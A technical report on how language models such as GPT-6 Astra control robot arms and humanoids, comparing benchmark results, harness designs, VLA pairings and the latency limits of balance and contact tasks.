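Berman and colleagues combined all their tests except navigation into one score, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. They chose how to weight the tests, and they created TwinFlipper, the navigation tasks and the three new arm tasks themselves. The score is useful for comparing models within the experiment, but there are no outside results to compare it with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

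Berman and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer made little difference in most tests and sometimes made the results worse. It helped GPT-5.4 with the legged robots and Mythos Preview with navigation, but made no major difference to how well any Claude model used the arm. They concluded that more reasoning alone was unlikely to overcome the models' weaknesses.

Tang and colleagues later tested two newer OpenAI models on the same 40 LIBERO tasks. These models also controlled the hand's position without a VLA.

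| Model | Medium reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.3% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.1% | 76.2% |

Even at medium reasoning, both models scored far above Mythos Preview's 5.5%. The setup may explain part of the difference, because in the later test a controller completed each movement before the model received new images, and one command could cover a longer distance. But the very large gain from reasoning comes from comparing the same model in the same setup. A plausible explanation is that the newer models read the images accurately enough for more reasoning to help. A model that has misjudged the plate's position by five centimetres gains little from thinking longer about how to reach it.

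Tang and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, without demonstrations. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, although the software that calculated and carried out the joint movements did not change. This supports what the cursor results suggested, that many failures with the arm came from poor decisions about where the hand should go. Success also depended on reasoning, and fell to 21.9% when the trained model reasoned only briefly.

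Other weaknesses have lasted longer. For example, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that newer Claude models still misread a robot's surroundings. Phillip Isola's essay *Robot-Use Agents* cites Anthropic's experiment as one sign that language models are becoming able to control robots, but adds that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than those with dedicated control systems.

The extra success has also not brought language models closer to 83 decisions a second. On a powerful data-centre processor, Tang and colleagues' model takes about 4.3 seconds for each decision when it reasons at length, or 0.23 decisions a second, which is within the range that Berman and colleagues measured. With brief reasoning it takes 1.1 seconds but loses most of its success. Unlike a VLA, it cannot yet plan chunks of movements reliably, so the arm moves to one position, stops and waits for the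 next.

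## GPT-6 Astra and its successors on real robot arms

When Anthropic published its experiment in July 2026, the best language model could complete 5.5% of the simulated kitchen tasks by placing the gripper itself. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a model for computer use, software engineering and science. Astra was also unusually good at 3D modelling, which made people wonder whether it could control a robot. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes what they tried. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap arm and some paintbrushes and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five attempts. Other people had it slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot.

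Astra could use camera images to work out where the gripper should go next, without relying on a trained robot model. Within about a week of its release, it ranked above every vision-language-action model (VLA) on the public leaderboard of RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

### One decision, from camera image to joint movement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran the RoboDojo test and published the whole exchange between the model and the robot. Suppose the robot has to pick up a pair of scissors. One decision goes like this, with invented numbers for the positions:

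1. The harness sends Astra three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist. It adds the position, angle and opening of each hand, the angles of the 12 arm joints, and the number of time steps left.
2. Astra estimates from the images where the scissors are and calls a function named `move_eef`. It might set the right hand's height to 0.78 metres and its sideways position to 0.21. Any value it leaves out stays as it is. It also writes a short note giving its reason.
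3. The software checks the target. If the hand can't reach it, Astra gets an error message and the arm stays still.
4. If the target is valid, a motion planner works out the inverse kinematics and a path for the joints, with a new set of joint angles every 40 milliseconds.
5. The robot follows the path, and the gripper opens or closes at the end.
6. Astra gets new images and a report of how far the hand ended up from its target, for example 20 millimetres.

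Astra can read the joint angles but cannot set them. The planner and the joint controllers still do that, as they did for older systems that placed the gripper. Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made routines for picking and placing because these would have solved part of each task for the model. They also gave Astra no distance measurements, so it had to judge depth from ordinary pictures.

Astra works in a closed loop from one movement to the next, but it gets no new images during a movement. In one failed trial, the robot reached for an object on a conveyor belt and missed because the object had moved on.

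The loop lets the model correct itself between movements. Zhang and colleagues altered the images or the movements in eight scenes where Astra had previously picked up the right object. Astra still succeeded in all eight when they turned the images upside down, but in only three when they shifted every movement at random by about ten centimetres. When they reversed the coordinate axes without explaining the change, it succeeded in four, and in one of those it wrote in its notes that it had estimated forward and back the wrong way round. The reversal also changed the limits in the function's description, which gave Astra one clue.

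### Ahead on average, behind on precision

Zhang and colleagues ran each of the 42 tasks 50 times, and Astra completed 472 of the 2,100 trials. The next table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained robot models on the leaderboard at the time.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
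| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from the first two groups. It arranged number blocks to make the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no trained model exceeded 4.7%. But it never got test tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. In a mahjong task, the robot has to play the tile that matches its opponent's. Astra picked out the correct tile in a recorded trial, but it completed none of its 50 trials. A VLA called G0.5 completed 90%.

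The comparison wasn't quite even, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring, and the trained models did not. But the description and the planner can't explain Astra's result on their own, since GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of the tasks with the same harness and DeepSeek-Flash completed 1.9%.

Astra's lead did not last long. By 12 October, the best published result on RoboDojo from a model trained on robot data was 29.6%. But by then, other researchers had found they could get much better results from Astra by changing the software around it.

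### What a better harness added

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, suspected that much of Astra's trouble with precise work came from the harness. In the trials, they saw the motion planner occasionally produce an unstable path that swept the arm across the table, and Astra got no new image until the sweep was over. They changed the harness to stop every movement after 0.8 seconds and send new images, so that Astra could continue or change course. They also kept all the images from a trial instead of only the last two sets, as the original harness had done.

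They tested each change in 111 trials covering all 42 tasks. The score in the table is out of 100 and includes credit for partly finished tasks.

| Harness | Score | Model cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | – |
| Keeps every image from the trial | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Also stops each movement after 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Also reports readings from the grippers | 39.8 | $5.51 |
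| Also shows estimated distances | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Also lets Astra calculate positions with code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

Some of the differences between neighbouring rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the total gain is too large for that. The share of trials that Astra completed in full rose from about 22% to 43%. On the precision tasks, the first two changes alone were enough for Astra to match DM0.5's score.

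Berman and colleagues had found that distance images did little for earlier models, but in a set of 42 trials, the images cut the number of times Astra closed the gripper on nothing from 41 to 16. Wang and colleagues used a program that estimated the distances from ordinary camera images. Its estimates were off by tens of centimetres, but Astra could apparently still use them to tell which things were nearer.

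Most of the remaining failures were specific to one task. For example, objects slipped out of the grippers, or an arm knocked something over while moving toward something else.

### Named movements, hand positions and joint angles

Wang and colleagues also used the same models and robots to compare command levels directly. Astra scored 38.0 when it gave positions for the hand and 34.6 when it called named operations instead. With 111 trials, a gap of 3.4 points doesn't show that named operations are worse, but it does suggest that they don't help Astra much, although nearly every system since SayCan had been based on ready-made movements.

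Toropov's comparison on the two-armed robot at Toloka seems to favour direct control far more strongly, but the result needs careful interpretation. Toropov ran two tests, each with 20 fixed scenes. In the first, the robot had to put the only object on the table into the only container. In the second, it had to pick a named object from three and put it into the correct one of two containers.

| Method | First test | Second, harder test |
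|---|---|---|
| Astra selects ready-made movements from text descriptions | 25% | – |
| Conventional program, written by Astra | 60% | 30% |
| Astra directs the hand from camera images | – | 90% |

The second test gives the clearest comparison. Direct control by Astra succeeded in 18 scenes and the conventional program in 6. The program used a trained network to find the objects, built a 3D model of the scene and planned a path. It was good at identifying the right object, but it needed rules in advance for every shape and failed almost every time on unusual ones such as clamps. Astra could look at a clamp and choose where to hold it. Each attempt with Astra cost about $5.

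The second test is clearly harder, since the conventional program did half as well on it as on the first. The gap between ready-made movements and direct control may therefore be even larger than the 65 points between 25% and 90%. But Astra also worked from text when it used ready-made movements and from images when it controlled the arm directly, and text may leave out details such as which way a clamp is lying. In Wang and colleagues' test, Astra had images in both versions, and the gap nearly disappeared. Most likely, Astra did badly at Toloka mainly because it had no images, and only partly because it was limited to a fixed list of movements.

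Astra completes fewer tasks when it gives joint angles instead of hand positions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large study by the Chinese AI developer SenseNova and its partners, tested both. On RoboDojo, Astra completed 15.6% of trials with hand positions and 9.7% with joint angles. On BEHAVIOR, a set of 100 simulated household tasks, it completed 37% with hand positions and 1% with joint angles. The researchers think hand positions are closer to how the model reasons about a scene. Inverse kinematics, which converts hand positions to joint angles, is also an exact calculation that ordinary software does well.

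Astra can do better with joint angles if it writes the software to compute them. In Bench2Dex, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms and many-jointed hands, it had to set every joint. Cai and colleagues first let it study recorded demonstrations and prepare notes and programs, including some for inverse kinematics. It then completed 26% of 78 trials in the standard number of steps, about the same as the best VLA, and 62% with ten times as many steps. One task it always completed eventually was playing a melody on a piano with both hands.

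### From 99% in simulation to real arms

Cai and colleagues report a success rate of 99.3% for Astra on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of rearranged tabletop scenes. To make the conditions as favourable as possible, they gave Astra notes from earlier practice on related tasks, up to ten times the usual number of steps, and a simulator that paused while it reasoned. The extra steps raised its success rate on LIBERO-PRO only slightly, from 98.3%, but made a large difference on RoboDojo. In those runs, Astra had completed 27.6% of the tasks by the standard limit and 81.9% by ten times that limit, mostly because it could keep correcting its mistakes. A trial of the longer length took more than three hours on average.

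The notes also helped, although Zhang and colleagues had found that a single demonstration made Astra perform worse. When they showed it one example of the task in a different layout, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with pictures and to 12.9% with a text description. They suspected that Astra was copying positions from the example that didn't fit the new scene. Cai and colleagues gave Astra many demonstrations and time to work out what they had in common, so it was less likely to copy any one of them. The notes helped less when the test tasks were unlike the ones Astra had studied.

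Both advantages are hard to provide on real robots. A new task usually comes without demonstrations, and a robot that makes ten times as many attempts may break something. Cai and colleagues therefore tested Astra on eight real robots without giving it demonstrations. A person wrote instructions on the robot's limits and sometimes on how to approach the task, and Astra usually had an hour per trial. The table shows some of the results with arms.

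| Task | Successes | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks in a box | 6 of 6 | 7–11 minutes |
| Nest containers in a bowl | 3 of 3 | 15–24 minutes |
| Put one roll of tape on another | 3 of 3 | 10 minutes (one trial timed) |
| Fold clothes, PiPER arm | 3 of 3 | 32–60 minutes |
| Fold a garment, Franka arm | 2 of 4 | 10–15 minutes |
| Insert a plug into a socket, three different arms | 0 of 11 | 7–37 minutes |

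The two folding results aren't comparable, because different people judged them and the accepted folds on the PiPER arm were still wrinkled. With rigid objects, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials across all the robots.

The four command levels were compared at the start on the plug task. The real arms failed at it much as one would expect from a model that sets only positions. On one Franka arm, the plug typically hit the socket on the first try, and the force triggered a protective stop that ended the trial. Two of the three trials on the PiPER arm ended in a collision fault at one of its joints. Astra had no direct reading of the load its commands put on the arm, so it couldn't ease off in time.

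The failures also had causes other than poor control of force. The plug hid the socket from the wrist camera, and the arm often could not reach a position with a better view. In some trials Astra picked up the plug without checking whether it could insert the plug at that angle. In one trial it was arguably too careful. After 117 tool calls, each small push was moving the plug less than the last, so Astra backed off by 2.2 millimetres and reported that it could not confirm the insertion.

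RoboCurve, which tested Astra in September, found the same contrast with more trials per task. The robot put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl, but the slot may allow an error of only a millimetre or two.

A better view can sometimes solve such a problem without better control. Cai and colleagues asked Astra to put a plastic flower into a vase. With one arm, the camera on the wrist looked straight down the stem and never showed the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. With two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. People who record demonstrations rarely move a camera to see better, because they can look at the vase themselves, so a VLA trained on their recordings has few examples of it.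 Zhang and colleagues saw Astra do the same with the test tubes, but the instructions they gave it had suggested this.

Hands with many joints were much harder for Astra to use than grippers. When Astra had to write its own code to grasp a toy with such a hand, it failed in all three one-hour trials. When a person wrote the grasp, Astra succeeded in all three, in 9 to 26 minutes. Ready-made movements like this one seem to help Astra when the movement is difficult to specify, and seem unnecessary when a simple gripper needs only a position and an angle.

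Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests with real arms before finishing them because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, although nobody was hurt. They thought Astra understood the tasks better than it could carry them out safely. *VICTR* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a small pilot study with two arms and five attempts per task. Astra always identified the right objects and what to do with them, but it was held back by execution, where trained robot models were still better.

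### Astra with a VLA underneath

If Astra understands the task and a VLA moves better, it makes sense to combine them. In Anthropic's experiment, such a combination helped only on tasks that were new to the VLA. Cai and colleagues tested the idea on RoboDojo, pairing Astra with a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo's tasks.

| Arrangement on RoboDojo | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
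| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra checks each movement that π0.5 proposes | 23.6% |
| Astra checks four movements at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra checks π0.5's movements and has notes from demonstrations | 54.2% |

The second row uses the same arrangement as SayCan and Gemini Robotics, and it did no better than the VLA alone. The pair did well only when Astra could change or reject a movement before the arm made it. The VLA's weakness probably helped, since π0.5 failed 93% of the time on RoboDojo and nearly any sensible correction was an improvement.

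Checking four movements at a time also used a little more than a third as many tokens as checking every one. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) found that help from a VLA could also reduce Astra's token use. Over 50 trials in each condition, Astra used 625 million tokens with the VLA and 1.13 billion without it. Together, Astra and the VLA succeeded 48% of the time on the part of RoboDojo that the team tested.

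### Which tasks have improved fastest

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about ten weeks after the first Astra. It scored 41.2% on the Ember-0 test from the robotics company XDOF, up from 19.6% for the first Astra.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts this in a longer trend. Playground, which tracks results on robot benchmarks, gives each model a rating that works like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points means that a model has ten times the odds of outscoring its rival on the same benchmark. For a lead of D points, the odds are

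odds = 10^(D / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051, compared with about 1250 for π0, the best model in the index in October 2024. The difference of about 800 points means that the odds of GPT-6.2 Astra beating π0 are 100 to 1. The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the first two places, ahead of every model built for robots.

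These odds measure how reliably one model beats another, but not by how much. Playground also reports figures that are easier to interpret. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% over the next three months.

Precision tasks improved fastest. They had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, but in the next three months the leader's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. This fits the first Astra's results on RoboDojo, where precision tasks were its worst group but gained the most from extra steps. Many of these failures must have come from wrong estimates of position, which better vision, better software and more attempts can all reduce. Newer models also reached near-perfect scores by writing programs in the successors to CaP-X, including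 on fitting a nut over a peg, which supports this explanation.

On RoboDojo-RC, a version of the benchmark with real robots, the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. A single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50 in model use, so each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, including failed attempts. Playground forecasts that if the pace of progress since September lasts another year, the best model will finish nine in ten of these tasks, taking about 3 minutes and costing about $12 for each. The forecast reductions in time and cost come only from fewer failures. At the slower pace of the previous two years, the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks.

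Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the last few tasks in a benchmark are often the hardest to solve. Speed also varies a lot between tests. In AA-Robotics v0.1, a set of eight tasks from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a task took about half an hour.

Playground thinks the labs have begun to train their models specifically for robots. Until October, a language model's coding skill predicted its robot rating fairly well. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, or about nine times the expected odds, and general intelligence scores don't explain the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon, another new model, is close to the old trend. Playground says public results can't settle the cause. If Playground is right, calling these models "general-purpose" needs some qualification, because a VLA is also a language model with further training on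 robots.

### The dispute over replacing VLAs

Some researchers expect a single model to take over both planning and movement. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that it was "totally possible to have one large model" that does both well. The evidence for this has since grown stronger. Language models now lead Playground's index, and changes to the harness alone doubled the share of RoboDojo trials that Astra completed. Language models also need no new demonstrations for each robot, whereas VLAs usually need them.

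Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, does not think Astra will take over everything. He told Williams that it is too slow and doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on the robot, so the robot would probably still need a small local model for when the internet connection fails. Haoxiang You of Yale said that Astra's abilities had shocked people in the field, but it was "not very useful" yet.

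The objection about size is partly about cost and may weaken as smaller models improve. Qwen3.8-27B, which ran on one workstation in Talwar and colleagues' tests, can already direct an arm through some simple tasks. But a robot in a factory or a home must do something safe when its connection drops and it can't reach a large model in a data centre.

Delay is the more serious problem. RoboDojo's standard step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but Cai and colleagues found that Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per trial. This does little harm when the robot is stacking blocks, since the blocks stay where they are. To test a task where delay matters, they built a simulated apartment in which time kept running while Astra computed, and had it fry an egg. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but that decision alone took eight seconds.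 The robot didn't turn the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg was charred.

In the same apartment, Astra also failed in ways that had little to do with speed. Astra left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. When an unfamiliar tap wouldn't close, it kept pushing the handle instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed. A VLA would probably not have done better. Better general models may well stop making these mistakes of attention and understanding.

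Tasks that involve contact are harder to judge. A faster Astra would still have failed to insert the plug if it couldn't see the socket or measure the contact force. With a force reading and a better camera view, it might find the hole even at its present speed, because a plug resting against a socket stays in place as long as something limits the force. A controller that makes the arm yield can limit the force without a VLA. A slipping bottle or a moving conveyor belt leaves much less time, so the robot needs a fast network or program that can choose a new movement by itself.

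## HomeBody and AA-Robotics-Sim: language models running humanoid robots

A robot arm on a table holds its position while GPT-6 Astra works out what to do next, so a slow decision usually only delays the task. A humanoid has to keep correcting its balance during that time, or it will fall over. It also has to stay balanced while it uses its hands, and everything they do shifts its weight.

Suppose a 35-kilogram robot stands with its centre of mass above its ankles and its toes ten centimetres in front of them. It stretches out its arms, which moves four kilograms of its weight 30 centimetres forward, and lifts a two-kilogram carton half a metre in front of it. The centre of mass of robot and carton together is now

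(4 · 30 + 2 · 50) / 37 ≈ 6 cm

in front of the ankles. The robot still stands, but it has used up more than half of its ten centimetres.

Now someone bumps into it from behind. Roboticists work out whether it can stay up from the capture point, the spot on the floor where the robot has to support itself in order to come to rest. If the centre of mass stays at a constant height h, the capture point is

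ξ = x + v · √(h / g)

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 70 centimetres, the square root comes to 0.27 seconds, so a bump that sets the body moving at 30 centimetres per second puts the capture point eight centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. With its arms at its sides, the robot could stop itself by pressing down with its toes. With the carton held out, the capture point is 14 centimetres ahead of the ankles, which is four centimetres beyond the toes, and the robot has to take a step. The distance beyond the toes then doubles about every fifth of a second. After half a second the robot needs a step of about 36 centimetres, which it may manage. After a full second it needs one of almost 1.8 metres.

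A language model that takes several seconds per decision cannot choose that step in time. Time is not the only difficulty, because no model in Anthropic's experiment could get a collapsed humanoid to its feet even though the simulator waited for every command.

### Training a controller to balance

Engineers now often use a network trained in simulation to keep a robot balanced. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one for the company's Figure 02 robot. The simulator ran thousands of copies of the robot at once, each with slightly different physical properties, and subjected them to different kinds of ground, trips, slips and shoves. A single network learned to control all of them, gathering years of simulated practice in a few hours. It then worked on the real robot without further tuning.

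A robot that uses its hands needs more than a walking controller, because reaching for something on the floor involves the legs and torso as well as the arm. *AMO* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) controls the whole body by combining reinforcement learning in simulation with trajectory optimization, a calculation that searches for the best movement within physical limits. One aim was to correct a bias in controllers that learn by imitating recorded motions. These controllers may do badly when the hands have to reach positions that the recordings rarely cover.

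### HomeBody: five skills and no VLA

AMO is the controller that keeps the robot upright in HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech. Many humanoids have a language model at the top, a vision-language-action model (VLA) in the middle and a whole-body controller at the bottom. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, asked whether a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra still needs the VLA. They took it out and had Astra call skills on a real Unitree G1, the humanoid that Anthropic had simulated. The library contains five:

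| Skill | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Navigate | Follows a planned route to a place on its map |
| Pick | Grasps and lifts an object that Astra has selected in the camera image |
| Place | Moves the object in its hand to a chosen point and releases it |
| Open drawer | Lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backward |
| Pick from drawer | Reaches into an open drawer and lifts an object clear of the edge |

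Before its first task, the robot explores the kitchen, going where Astra directs it and recording camera images, laser scans and its own joint angles. Astra uses these recordings to build a digital twin of the room. The laser scans supply the room's dimensions, which Astra would otherwise have to estimate from the images. The software also stores where the robot stood when it took each image, so the twin works as a memory. When someone asked for their medicine without saying where it was, Astra found the right drawer in the stored images and sent the robot there. SayCan's developers had to supply object locations themselves.

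*GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains what happens inside a skill. To pick something up, Astra supplies only a point in the image and which hand to use. One network outlines the object at that point, and another uses a stereo camera's two views to estimate its distance. Ordinary geometry then gives the grasp position. A planner works out a smooth path and the joint angles along it, and checks that the arm will not hit anything.

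The head camera moves as the robot leans towards a table, and an error of a few centimetres is enough to miss the object. The software therefore keeps tracking the object and uses new images to correct the hand's approach. If the fingers close on nothing, the skill can try another grasp or move the robot's feet, up to a fixed number of times. It reports the problem to Astra, with the reason, only if these attempts fail. This leaves less to the language model than *Inner Monologue* did, where the model had to decide on every retry.

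The arms and hands receive commands at 250 Hz and AMO updates at 50 Hz, while Astra takes seconds to choose the next skill. If it takes five seconds, AMO can update 250 times in the meantime. The perception and planning software runs on a laptop with a powerful graphics card, but Astra runs remotely, so a slow connection delays the next skill without making the robot fall.

In the drawer skill, the robot hooks the handle and walks backward while AMO coordinates its legs and torso with its arm. If it pulled with its arm alone, the arm would soon run out of room and the pull would upset its balance. The hooking, pulling and stepping belong to one routine, which avoids the kind of join between separately designed movements that Carvalho and Nolfi warn about. The robot still needs a second try in the researchers' video of the skill.

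### How much HomeBody establishes

Huh and colleagues demonstrated two complete tasks. In one, the robot gathered the coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. In the other, it fetched the medicine, handed it over and threw out a carton. The demonstrations show that a humanoid can do such work in an unfamiliar kitchen without a VLA, but two tasks on video are too few to estimate a success rate. A VLA might have done the work faster or more reliably.

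The robot was slow, and 智东西 noted that the kitchen videos are heavily sped up. Picking from a drawer seems to take up some of the time, since its clip plays at 14 times real speed and then at 4 times, while four other single-skill clips play at 1.25 times. Astra's pauses and hardware limits, such as hand motors that heat up during long tasks, add further delays.

Huh and colleagues trained no new network for the kitchen. HomeBody uses several networks that other people had trained, including AMO and those that outline objects and estimate distances, but it has no network that learned household tasks from demonstrations. For fairly light objects like cartons and coffee bags, geometry and visual correction seem to be a workable substitute.

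The library also limits the robot in the way SayCan's list did. 雷峰网 gives the example of wiping a table, a movement Astra cannot add to the library by reasoning about it. Part of this limit comes from the interface, which is designed to keep Astra from setting the hand's path. A model that could set hand positions might manage to push a sponge across a table, just as Claude Opus 5.5 found its own way of getting a book under a low shelf. But pressing on the table would also push a humanoid away from it, so the balance controller would have to cope with whatever movement the model chose.

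### AA-Robotics-Sim: ten tasks after five practice runs

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduces AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which gives language models more freedom, in a simulator. A model works through a coding harness to control a G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model first gets five practice episodes at a task, each in a new scene, and may keep only the files it has written, such as notes, code and skills. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as another melody to play. Each test starts from a fresh copy of the practice files, so the model cannot carry anything over from one test scene to the next.

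| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the melody |
| Chess | The board shows checkmate and the hand is open |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, with the hands away |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum of the washing machine |
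| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on a cart that the belt brings |
| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. From these scores, Astra and Fable each earned about a quarter of the available credit in the episodes they failed, and Sol a little over a fifth. Astra therefore leads almost entirely because it finishes more tasks. The three models were only four points apart on the firm's test with real arms. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores of 79 for Astra, 75 for Fable and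 78 for Sol.

The results varied widely by task. Every model reached the goal in every navigation episode, and most usually played the full piano melody. Astra succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. Those three tasks and navigation account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. Together, the models put only five dishes in the rack in 90 episodes. No model got any laundry into the machine, so the rule that every piece must be in the drum does not explain the failure.

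### What the scores measure

The perfect navigation record is weak evidence that language models can balance a humanoid. In July the best models balanced a simulated G1 poorly even with unlimited time for each command. By November every model tested, strong or weak, walked one to its goal without failing. This sudden, uniform improvement would be very surprising if each model had to do the balancing itself. More likely, a ready-made controller handled the legs and the models chose the route, as with HomeBody and the robot dog in Anthropic's navigation tests. Artificial Analysis describes the models as "directly controlling" the humanoid, but that probably doesn't include keeping it upright.

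Most of the success criteria also allow slow work. On the piano, rhythm doesn't matter and only the last key presses count, so a model can hit a wrong key, start again and still succeed. A chess piece stays where it is while the model computes. The conveyor and pouring tasks could test speed, but only if the simulated clock keeps running during computation. If water flows at 20 ml per second, 100 ml pours out during a five-second wait for the next command. If the clock is paused, no water flows during the wait, and a good score reflects accurate positioning and a sensible choice of angle.

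A slow model can also keep up by writing code in advance. During practice, it can write a routine that tips the kettle, monitors the flow and tips it back, then save the routine for the test. Such practice helped ASPIRE a great deal on tabletop tasks and probably helped here too. A score after five practice runs does not measure how often a robot succeeds on its first attempt at a task.

Some simulators leave out low-level control. *HomeLoop* (2026), another test of household robots, includes the G1 but runs its benchmark on a related robot with a wheeled base instead of legs. The robots move "kinematically", meaning the software changes their positions directly without calculating the forces that would produce the movement, so they cannot lose their balance. To pick something up, a robot's hand has to close on one of the grasp points marked on the object. *HomeLoop* can test whether a model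 sends the robot to the right room for the right object, but it explicitly leaves low-level control to later research.

The dish and laundry results in AA-Robotics-Sim are the most likely to involve fine motor control. A dish is thin, lies flat on a table and has to go into a rack, and cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it. But the first GPT-6 Astra could already fold clothes with a real arm, so a newer model should be able to handle cloth. The humanoid also has to carry the laundry from a chair to the machine and reach into the drum. Its three-fingered hands are probably harder to use than simple grippers, since the first Astra also had trouble with many-jointed hands.
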